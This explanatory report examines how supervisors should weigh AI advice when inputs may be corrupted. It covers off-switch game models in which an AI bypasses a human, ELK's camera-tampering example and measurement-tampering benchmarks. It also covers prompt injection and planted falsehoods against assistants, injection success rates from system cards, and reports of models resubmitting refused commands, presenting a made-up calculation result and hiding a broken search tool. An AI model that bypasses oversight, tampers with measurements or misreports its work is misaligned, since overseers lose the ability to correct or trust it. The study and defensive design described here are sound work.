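A supervisor who half-trusts an adviser might follow about half of its recommendations, which can work well over a long series of decisions where each mistake is easy to repair. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method called "drop or trust blindly". At each step, the method follows the advice with a fixed probability and otherwise uses a standard rule that needs no advice.

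In one application, Dallot and colleagues consider a computer that must repeatedly decide which item to remove from its fast memory to make room for another. If the memory holds 1,000 items, the standard rule makes the computer load items at most about 15 times as often as the minimum possible. Following the advice half the time lowers this limit to 4 times if the advice is always right, and raises it to about 30 times if the advice is always malicious. Removing the wrong item only means the computer must load it again. Dallot and colleagues say their model is best suited to long sequences, and that this kind of analysis gives deceptively simple guarantees for one-off problems such as ski rental.

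Following only part of a plan can be much worse when its steps depend on one another. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give a five-state example that they suggest could represent a doctor and a newly introduced treatment. The doctor's usual treatment leads to a good outcome, worth 1 in every later period. The recommended plan starts with the new treatment, which gives an extra benefit of 0.1, and then leads to the same good outcome. But if the doctor starts the new treatment and then returns to the usual one, the outcome is worth −1 in every later period.

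Suppose each period counts half as much as the one before. Always following the plan is worth 0.55, and ignoring it is worth 0.50. A doctor who follows each recommendation with a probability of one half has three possible results:

| What the doctor does | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Never starts the new treatment | 50% | 0.50 |
| Starts it and completes the plan | 25% | 0.55 |
| Starts it and then returns to the usual practice | 25% | −0.45 |

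The average is 0.275, about half the value of either consistent policy. Even a doctor who follows 90 per cent of the recommendations gets only 0.455, and would have to follow more than 95 per cent of them to do better than a doctor who ignores the plan.

The loss grows when later periods carry more weight. If each period counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, always following the plan gains only 0.1 over ignoring it, but following it 90 per cent of the time loses about 17.6. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any level of adherence below 100 per cent. London Business School's summary of the research, *The best decisions are not the best advice* (2024), warns of "catastrophic failure" even when people seldom deviate.

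That warning is about possible losses, and the losses in simulations were smaller. In a machine-repair problem, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compared a plan that assumed perfect adherence with one designed for the operator's actual adherence. The plan that assumed perfect adherence did up to 13 per cent worse when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine, and up to 4 per cent worse when the operator's habits were more sensible.

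Departing from a plan can also help. In a version of the same example where the doctor's usual second step is better than the recommended one, following the advice half the time would be worth 0.775, more than either policy alone. When decisions are independent, as with separate patients who each need one decision, following the advice only some of the time gives a weighted average of the two policies' values.

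A supervisor who discovers corrupted data halfway through a plan may still be right to abandon it. But a fallback that suited the original situation may be unsafe in the one the plan has created. Before starting, the supervisor should work out, for each later stage, what to do if the advice becomes unusable. If there is no safe way out of some stage, starting the plan means relying on all the advice needed to get past it.

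### Which decisions allow hedging?

A supervisor can hedge only if some smaller or earlier action would keep much of the benefit of good advice and avoid much of the harm of bad advice. Such an action may exist when the supervisor can split the decision into parts, take it in stages, or reverse it with little loss.

| Decision | Possible hedge | Does it limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a floodgate | Open it partway | Yes, because small errors do much less harm than large ones |
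| Investing on a banker's tip | Invest part of the account | Yes, the loss can't exceed the amount invested |
| Buying computers to meet forecast demand | Rent cloud capacity first | Yes, but the rent is wasted if the forecast is right |
| Introducing a treatment for many patients | Treat a small segment first | Yes, if the results arrive before the hospital expands it |
| Sending more power along a line | Add a few megawatts | Only if the line has capacity to spare |
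| Climbing after a terrain alert | Climb less steeply | Not reliably, because the aircraft may still hit the ground |
| Operating on one patient | Order another test first | Only before the operation, which the surgeon can't undo |
| Launching missiles | Issue a preliminary command | Only before the launch, which nobody can undo |

A small step isn't always safe. In the substation example, line B already carried its limit of 80 megawatts while its meter read 50, so adding 5 megawatts instead of 30 would make the overload smaller but wouldn't prevent it. A trial step is also uninformative if the supervisor judges the result with the same corrupted instrument.

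A supervisor who faces many irreversible decisions can sometimes spread the risk across them. A surgeon can't perform half an operation, but a hospital can limit how many patients have that operation on an AI's advice. Pokou (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Online Allocation under Unreliable Advice*, combines advice with a conservative fallback over a series of irreversible allocations, and proves that the loss grows only in proportion to the error in the advice, if that error is bounded. Nobody can spread the risk of a decision that arises only once, such as whether to launch a nuclear strike.

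## What if the AI knows more about its inputs than the supervisor?

An AI often knows things that its supervisor doesn't, including things about its own inputs. If it can also act without permission, it has to decide whether to ask the supervisor first. Even an AI that shares the supervisor's goals may have reason not to ask.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision with a robot that is considering one action. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action is. Switching off has a value of 0.

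Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's expected payoffs are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting for a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is harmful.
- Waiting for a human who makes the wrong choice with probability e: 0.6 × 10 × (1−e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Waiting beats acting only when e, the human's error rate, is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the robot should wait only if the human's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is harmful. A robot that is 95 per cent sure its action is not harmful should wait only for a human who errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

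Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot free information about the action, which cannot make a good decision-maker worse off. A robot that is certain of the action's value learns nothing useful from that choice, so it should bypass any human who might decide wrongly.

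They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is:

gain = σ² × S − |μ| × R

S measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's true value, and R is the chance that the human reverses what the robot would have done. The first term is the benefit from reversals that depend on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if reversals were random, as when lightning cuts its power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor.

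Designers can make a robot wait more often by making it less certain, but a robot that is too uncertain is not much use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a fine balance. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss of value was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When obedience costs value

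A robot that has watched someone for a while may be able to tell when an order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to work out what the person wants. The paper proves that if the person sometimes errs and the robot's model of the person is correct, the second robot does better on average.

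For example, suppose a robot starts by thinking that someone is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and knows that they order the one they prefer 80 per cent of the time. After three orders for tea and then one for coffee, the odds are 16 to 1 that they prefer tea. A robot that then serves tea will be right 94 per cent of the time, while one that obeys the last order and serves coffee will be right only 6 per cent of the time.

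But this robot can do worse than an obedient one if its model leaves out something the person cares about. If the person prefers coffee on cold mornings and the robot's model doesn't include temperature, the robot may treat every order for coffee as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model was missing features disobeyed too often, while one whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

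In one proposed test for missing features, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If it often can't, the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did little harm when they weren't.

### When each side sees only part of the picture

In the original off-switch game, the human has all the information the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human is still perfectly rational and the AI still shares the human's goals, but each may have information that the other lacks.

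In one of their examples, a person wants an AI's help to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has a piece of code for the job, and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
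|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Running the code is worth 2 on average on version 2.0 and −1 on version 1.0, so if the AI always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, with the person still approving only on version 2.0. The gain comes from version 1.0, where legacy code works but the person would have blocked it.

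If the AI could tell the person which code it had, they could get a payoff of 2 without the AI bypassing the person. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is an optimal strategy if the AI can communicate everything it observes, or if the person already knows it. If the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI ask less. A variant of the example has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code, A and B. Both types are worth 3 on version 2.0. Type A is worth 1 on version 1.0 and −2 on version 1.1, while type B is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 3 on version 1.1. If the person knows only the first digit of the version, they approve only on 2.0, and the AI always asks. Compared with asking, running type A without approval would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1. If the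 person knows the full version, they also approve on 1.1, and the AI should then run type A without asking. The loss on version 1.1 now happens whether or not the AI asks, so running type A without asking only adds the gain on version 1.0.

### How a little communication can reduce deference

Limited communication can have the same effect. The following example adapts one from Garber and colleagues' appendix. An AI knows which of three spare parts is in stock, and an engineer knows which of four machines has broken. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and fitting the part has these payoffs:

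| | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Machine 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Machine 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Machine 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The best strategy depends on how much the AI can tell the engineer:

| What the AI can send | Best strategy for the AI | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always ask | 2.50 |
| One of two signals | Ask about A and B, but fit C without asking | 3.25 |
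| One of three signals | Always ask | 3.58 |

With two signals, the AI does best to use them to distinguish A from B, because confusing those parts does a lot of harm. That leaves no signal for C, so the AI fits C without asking, since C does little harm in the wrong machine. If the AI always asked, C would have to share a signal with A or B, and the expected payoff would be at most 3.17.

The payoffs here differ slightly from those in Garber and colleagues' example. With their payoffs and two signals, always asking does exactly as well as bypassing the human, so the example does not quite show that the AI must ask less. A small change to the payoffs breaks the tie, and their general claim still holds.

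A supervisor should therefore treat the AI's request as evidence. In the file example, a person who knows the AI's strategy can infer that the code is modern when the AI asks. Garber and colleagues also show that people who ignore this evidence sometimes do worse when they know more. An AI that shares their goals can then have a reason to keep information from them.

Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision, and that both sides want the same thing. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise. They also warn that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so an AI that bypasses people to maximise it may still be concerning.

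### If the AI's own information is corrupted

None of these models includes falsified inputs, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI that lacks a key fact may choose an action the human knows would be disastrous. The conclusions in the rest of this section are inferences from the models.

Suppose that, based on an AI's data, an action has a 95 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −10. The supervisor makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. There is also a 20 per cent chance that the data are corrupted, in which case the action is equally likely to be good or bad.

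| | Expected payoff if the AI assumes clean data | Actual expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Ask a supervisor with separate evidence | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Ask a supervisor who would believe the same false data | 8.5 | 6.8 |

An AI that assumes its data is uncorrupted will bypass the supervisor when it should ask. If it allows for corruption, it will ask a supervisor who has separate evidence whenever the chance of corruption is above about 11 per cent. Doubt about its inputs therefore leads the AI to ask, just as doubt about what the supervisor wants does.

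The third row assumes that a supervisor who sees the corrupted data always approves the action. This supervisor still blocks most harmful actions when the data are clean, but doesn't block any harmful action that looks good because of corrupted data. So without an independent check, the supervisor's final say gives no protection against corrupted data.

In the file example, bypassing the person was justified because the AI knew something about the code that the person didn't. If the AI mistakes each type of code for the other with probability q, the strategy's expected payoff falls from 1.75 to 1.75 − 2q. Always asking is still worth 1, so bypassing the person is better only while q is below 37.5 per cent. If a forger makes all code look like legacy code, the AI runs everything without asking and the expected payoff is 0.5. The person then gets no requests, which is a warning sign if they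 know that half the code should be modern.

Corrupted data can also act like the missing features in Milli and colleagues' model. An AI with a false reading may conclude that a supervisor's override is a mistake, when the supervisor is reacting to something real that the AI's data don't show. An AI that can't explain repeated overrides should suspect its inputs and obey. The supervisor therefore has a reason to insist on the final say, even over an AI that is usually better informed.

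### The guarded diamond

An AI may also have information that would expose a false input, but the supervisor may not know how to get it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions that lead to footage in which the diamond looks safe to people.

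Some actions keep thieves out. Others would let the diamond disappear but put a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The footage would look just as good as if the diamond were safe, so the search may select one of these deceptive actions even though nobody designed the AI to deceive.

To predict the footage correctly, the AI has to work out that someone will tamper with the camera. In that sense it knows the footage will be false. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report facts like this, which are in its internal calculations but not in its ordinary output.

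More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors. But they expect that a sophisticated enough plan could defeat every sensor, and they consider it dangerous to rely on sensors while a powerful AI searches for plans that fool them. The statistical limits on sensor checks also apply if the AI can reach most of the sensors.

### ARC's proposals and counterexamples

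Christiano and colleagues try to break their own proposals. A builder suggests a way to train an AI to answer honestly, and a breaker describes a plausible case in which the method would fail. The goal is a method with no known counterexample, much as a worst-case rule has to hold against every form of corruption.

Their first proposal is to add to the AI a "reporter" that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in cases they can't follow.

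The counterexample is that two very different reporters would give the same answers in training:

- A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the AI's model of the world and puts them into human terms. For instance, the AI might record what is at each point in space, and the translator would use this to work out whether the diamond is in the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

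Both reporters are right about simple cases, but when the AI tampers with the camera in a way no person could detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. The training data give no reason to prefer the translator. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

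A supervisor can learn much more from such a reporter's warnings than from its reassurances. Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of plans with good-looking footage involve undetectable tampering, and that the reporter is equally likely to be a translator or a simulator. If it reports that the diamond is safe, the chance of tampering falls only to about 5 per cent. If it reports that the diamond is gone, the supervisor can be sure this is true, because a simulator would never contradict convincing footage. More tests on simple cases won't show which kind of reporter it is, since both kinds would pass them.

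A supervisor can also compare the reporter's answers with what the AI does. If the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe, but the AI is locking the exits to stop a thief from leaving with it, the supervisor has good reason to doubt the answer.

Christiano and colleagues also consider richer training data, but argue that no version they tried solves the problem. Better tools might help people label harder cases correctly, but a reporter could then simulate a person with those tools. It would still be wrong about any tampering that person would miss.

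Christiano and colleagues consider training methods that favour honest reporters over others that fit the data equally well, and find these insufficient too. Favouring the simplest reporter, for example, could fail if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, because translating them could be more complicated than simulating a person. They call the task of matching an AI's concepts to human ones "ontology identification", and consider it a crucial part of the problem.

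The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case, but acknowledged that the failures might not come up in practice. The Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later attempt to tell whether the AI predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond will be there or because someone will tamper with the camera. A detector of this kind could warn the supervisor that a prediction has an unusual explanation, without translating everything the AI knows.

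### Tests on measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research tested a narrower version of the problem on language models. They looked at cases in which several measurements all indicate success, and asked whether a method could use a model's internal calculations to tell whether the success was real or the measurements were false.

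Each of the four datasets used by Roger and colleagues has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may be wrong. The detection methods could use the measurements from both parts, but not the true answers for the untrusted part. Roger and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random real success above a random false one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. They also trained a detector on the true answers to estimate the best achievable score.

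| Dataset | What the detector has to judge | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Three checks of the list | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really reaches a profit target | Three checks by an auditor, with results predicted by GPT-4 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
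| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that would trigger three edits | Whether the edited text shows signs of each edit | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the best achievable score |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description requires | Tests of the program | The new methods did worse than the baselines |

The last dataset is the closest to an everyday problem. One of its examples is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It still passes two tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

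The method that did best on the stories and text properties learns from cases in which the measurements disagree. If two checks find a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The method learns how the model's internal calculations differ between those cases and trusted ones, then checks for the same differences when every measurement is positive. In the untrusted training data for the diamond dataset, a supervisor who relied on agreement alone would have been wrong in one in five of the cases where all the measurements were positive.

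It is unclear how well the methods did on the diamond dataset because the paper's text and summary table conflict. According to the text, all of the methods did much worse than the detector trained on true answers, but the table shows four of them performing close to it.

These results are also weak evidence about current systems. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and none of them had tampered with anything, because Roger and colleagues created the false measurements themselves. Their methods also produce scores rather than reliable probabilities, so a supervisor couldn't put the scores directly into Bayes' rule.

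Another weakness of learning from disagreement is that it needs examples of tampering that partly failed. If an AI always deceived every sensor at once, the detector would have none to learn from.

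## What changes when the inputs are text and the adviser is a language model?

In most of the earlier cases the inputs were measurements, such as an altitude or a power flow. A language model takes in text, and has learned from huge amounts of it how to continue or answer what it is given. When developers connect one to a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system, it becomes an assistant that can read, recommend and act. Anyone who can get the assistant to read their text can then try to influence it without breaking into a computer.

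Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant to pay a supplier's invoice that arrived by email. The bookkeeper is the supervisor, and the email is an input that a stranger may have written.

### Why a language model can mistake information for an order

A well-built payment program keeps commands and data apart. It treats whatever someone types in the payee box as a name. A language model receives the bookkeeper's request, the developer's standing rules and the supplier's email as one sequence of text, with no such separation.

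An essay on the blog Schneier on Security explains that nothing in a language model's input can reliably mark which parts carry authority. A developer can put markers around untrusted text or train the model to rank some instructions above others, but an attacker can include the same markers or claim the higher rank. Attackers exploit the model's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is also what makes it useful.

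Training makes models much better at ignoring orders from strangers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will ignore them. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Security researchers call a planted instruction a prompt injection. For example, the supplier's email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the firm's other mail to a stranger. The email might instead contain a planted falsehood, such as a claim that the supplier has changed its bank account. An assistant that accepts this claim will pay a thief while doing exactly what the bookkeeper asked.

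Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two messages from a website that sells airline tickets for £100. One orders the assistant to ignore cheaper competitors. The other promises to refund 90 per cent of the price after three days, which would be an excellent offer if it were true. A filter that looks for commands won't flag the second message because it contains no instruction. The wording is little help either, because an AI can write false claims in the style of true ones. A well-made falsehood is consistent with everything else in the document, just as falsified meter readings can obey the physics of the grid.

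An assistant can refuse to follow nearly all instructions in web pages and still be useful, but it has to rely on some of what it reads. To detect a falsehood, it needs evidence from another source.

Manipulated text can also stop advice from reaching the supervisor. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that ranks security alerts for a company. If the assistant treats planted text as an instruction, it may downgrade a serious incident and never pass it to a human analyst, who then has no recommendation to question.

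### How often do planted instructions succeed?

Developers now publish measurements in system cards, the reports on safety and capabilities that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. In a competition, people tried to make assistants leak private data, destroy files or send money in 28 scenarios. The test reuses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked against several models.

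| Model | Chance of success with one attempt | Chance of success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts for its newer model, Astra. Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks for this test, so the result does not show that Astra is four times as easy to mislead as Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0 per cent on the set used for Astra and 20.0 per cent on the set used for Opus 5.

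The risk also depends on what the assistant is doing. Anthropic tested Opus 5 against attackers who refined their methods by trial and error. They had 200 attempts per scenario when the assistant was coding or operating a computer through its screen, and 10 when it was browsing the web. The extra safeguards in the last column inspect incoming text for planted instructions. In the browsing test, a second program also blocked dangerous actions.

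| Task | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | The same, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent.

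The zero for web browsing is less conclusive than it looks. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a true rate of about 2 per cent could still have produced this result. Real attackers also look for the scenarios that testers missed.

### Why one success rate is not enough

If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 38 per cent of the time. The measured rate is about half that, which suggests that attacks work repeatedly in a few scenarios and rarely in the rest. In the test of Opus 5 operating a computer, for example, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. A user whose task resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the average of 0.54 per cent.

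An attack with a low success rate can still matter when many assistants read the same text. If 10,000 of them read a web page containing an attack that works 0.2 per cent of the time, about 20 will follow the attacker's instructions. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers can rarely practise on the exact system they want to mislead, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

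The number of attacks in a test can be misleading too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

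The researchers attribute this partly to each tool rewording the same few tricks, so the larger collection contained more copies but not more kinds of attack. They tested only forty tasks and chose ones already known to be vulnerable, but they saw the same pattern in three of their four comparisons. A supervisor who hears that an assistant has survived thousands of attacks should therefore ask how many different methods those attacks used.

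### Does fact-checking stop planted falsehoods?

All these rates measure how often a model follows a planted instruction. To measure how often models accept planted falsehoods, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with an AI's help, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Each of 19 models played a research assistant that had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user.

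He then ran three more versions of the test, in which the model also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of the source, or both.

| Extra information | Average share of misleading documents passed on | Range across the 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62% to 98% |
| Fact-check | 39% | 3% to 77% |
| Warning about the source | 15% | 0% to 50% |
| Both | 5% | 0% to 32% |

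Without help, the models relayed nearly every fake charity appeal. Schlichtkrull had expected charity to be a weak point because donors want to act quickly after a disaster, before reliable evidence is available. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. The smallest Llama model relayed 78 per cent of the documents and the largest 95 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

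The results show that models can use good evidence when they have it, but finding it is harder. Schlichtkrull prepared the fact-checks himself, and he reports that the best automated systems correctly judge only 60 to 65 per cent of real-world claims. Suppose a checker is right 62 per cent of the time, for true and false claims alike. If it rejects a claim that had a 10 per cent chance of being false, that chance rises only to 15 per cent. Attackers can also plant false material where the checker looks for evidence.

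Since all 60 documents were misleading, a model that discarded every document with a warning would have scored perfectly. The test therefore cannot measure how much true information such a model would discard.

Checking every claim would also be slow and expensive. Schlichtkrull suggests that assistants check the claims that could do the most harm, and look first in databases of earlier fact-checks, because false claims often recur. These databases would help with a well-known scam but not with a false bank account that a thief invented for one firm.

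### "Approve this action?"

Many assistants ask for permission before they act. The bookkeeper might see a request to approve a payment of £4,200 to Harper Supplies for invoice 118. If the model has used the email's false bank details, the request will still look right, because the name, amount and invoice number are correct. The bookkeeper is then checking the model's description of the payment, and the email that corrupted the payment also shaped that description. A summary of a conversation can also carry a planted instruction forward, according to the essay on Schneier on Security.

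A better approval screen would bypass the model. Ordinary software can compare the account number in the payment order with the one the firm paid last time and warn the bookkeeper if it is new. The email could not have altered that warning.

A confirmation prompt also covers only the actions that trigger it. OpenAI gives its models a written policy on when to pause for approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages. It tested the policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often something went wrong.

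| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped most with transactions and did not reduce Astra's leaks. This may be because a purchase is easy to recognise as risky, while a leak can look like ordinary work. The test measured only the model's behaviour, so it does not show how many bad requests a user would approve.

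Asking for a user's approval less often can make the user safer when there are too many requests to examine properly. Suppose an assistant makes 100 requests a day, one of which is harmful, and the user has time to examine ten. If the user picks ten at random, the chance of examining the harmful one is 10 per cent. If the software asks only about the ten actions it rates riskiest, and these include the harmful one nine times out of ten, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

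Approval rates are a poor measure of whether users are paying attention. In this example, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 per cent of requests and a careless one 100 per cent. To measure attention, an employer could insert a few test requests that users should refuse and count how many they refuse.

Some models add to the reviewer's burden by resubmitting refused commands. OpenAI tested how its models respond when a second AI, acting as reviewer, refuses a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, nearly always by submitting a similar command, while Astra never tried to get round it. A human reviewer might eventually approve a repeated request out of weariness, so the software should count a rephrased request as a repeat and show the earlier refusal.

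### Letting text inform the answer but not choose the action

Another approach is to design the assistant so that untrusted text cannot control what it does, for example by dividing the work between two models. The first receives only the bookkeeper's request and writes a fixed plan to find the amount on the invoice and pay it to the account on file. The second reads the email but has no access to the payment system and can return only a number. A hidden instruction to forward the firm's mail then has no effect, because the model that reads it cannot send anything and the plan does not include forwarding mail.

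This design also stops the false bank account, but only because the plan takes the account from the firm's own records. A false amount would still get through. More generally, Schlichtkrull points out that defences against planted instructions do not cover false data that leaves the sequence of steps unchanged. The bookkeeper needs another rule for false data of this kind, such as a limit on any payment that does not match an order.

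Fixed rules can also restrict a single model. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes rules outside the model that limit which web addresses its assistant can open or send information to. The company uses them because no detector catches every planted instruction. These rules do not interpret the email, so its wording cannot change which addresses they block.

An assistant that has to plan its actions before reading any untrusted text can do less. If the bookkeeper asks it to "do whatever the auditor's email asks", the actions depend on the email, so the assistant cannot plan them beforehand. The bookkeeper can have the assistant list what the auditor wants and then approve each step, which takes more time but keeps the choice with a person.

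Cruder ways of keeping out untrusted text can reduce an assistant's usefulness even more. Help Net Security reports on PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, along with any information in it that the user needs. During one type of attack, an assistant behind this filter completed 16 per cent of its users' tasks, compared with 62 per cent for the same model with no attack and no special protection.

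The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers instead trained the model to check before each action whether it served the user's request. The trained model completed 65 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, so the training did little to make it overcautious. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, but attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 most vulnerable tasks. Unlike a fixed plan, this training leaves the decision to a model that is reading the attacker's text.

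### What can a user infer from a claim?

The source of a claim is often the best evidence a user has. In Schlichtkrull's test, a warning about the source helped more than a refutation of the claim. But the user has to find out who wrote the text, not just where it appeared, since a reputable website may carry comments from strangers and anyone can put a supplier's name on an email. The bookkeeper can ask the supplier about the new account by calling the number on an old invoice, because the number in the email would reach the thief.

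Agreement among sources is weaker evidence when they may have copied one another. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a typical website repeats true claims 80 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent. The table shows how likely the claim is to be true when every site the assistant finds repeats it.

| Sites that agree | If the sites are independent | If there is a 50% chance that all copied the first |
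|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% |

If sites may have copied their information, ten that agree are slightly less convincing than three, for the same reason that a long run of matching tests cast doubt on the Roman pot. An assistant that reports "ten sources confirm this" is not much help unless it also traces where the ten got their information. Schlichtkrull notes that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together. He also describes a method that keeps planted documents from crowding genuine ones out of search results, but the model may still treat the planted ones as true.

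The model's stated confidence deserves even less weight, because it may reflect how well the answer fits the text without allowing for the chance that the text is false. If an assistant is 95 per cent sure of a claim assuming its source is honest, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the claim is a planted lie, the user should be only about 86 per cent sure.

Models also overstate their confidence when nobody has manipulated anything. Anthropic reviewed more than a million records of Opus 5's training and found a "surprising number" of cases in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. People who tried the model before its release complained that it made unsupported claims and later withdrew them. In one rare case, the model calculated 3,300 as the answer to a multiple-choice question, found that this was not one of the options, and presented 3,600 as the result of its calculation.

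The supervisor also needs to verify a model's claim that it checked something. OpenAI gave its models tasks that required a web search when the search tool was not working. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final answer ten times as often as Astra. If the software keeps its own log of the pages a model opened, the supervisor can at least see whether a search took place.

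## How well do people tell sound advice from corrupted advice?

The rules for weighing advice assume that supervisors use their evidence well. The closest field test of that assumption comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault fed wrong data to a risk model and staff had to work with its scores.

### A hotline with a faulty risk score

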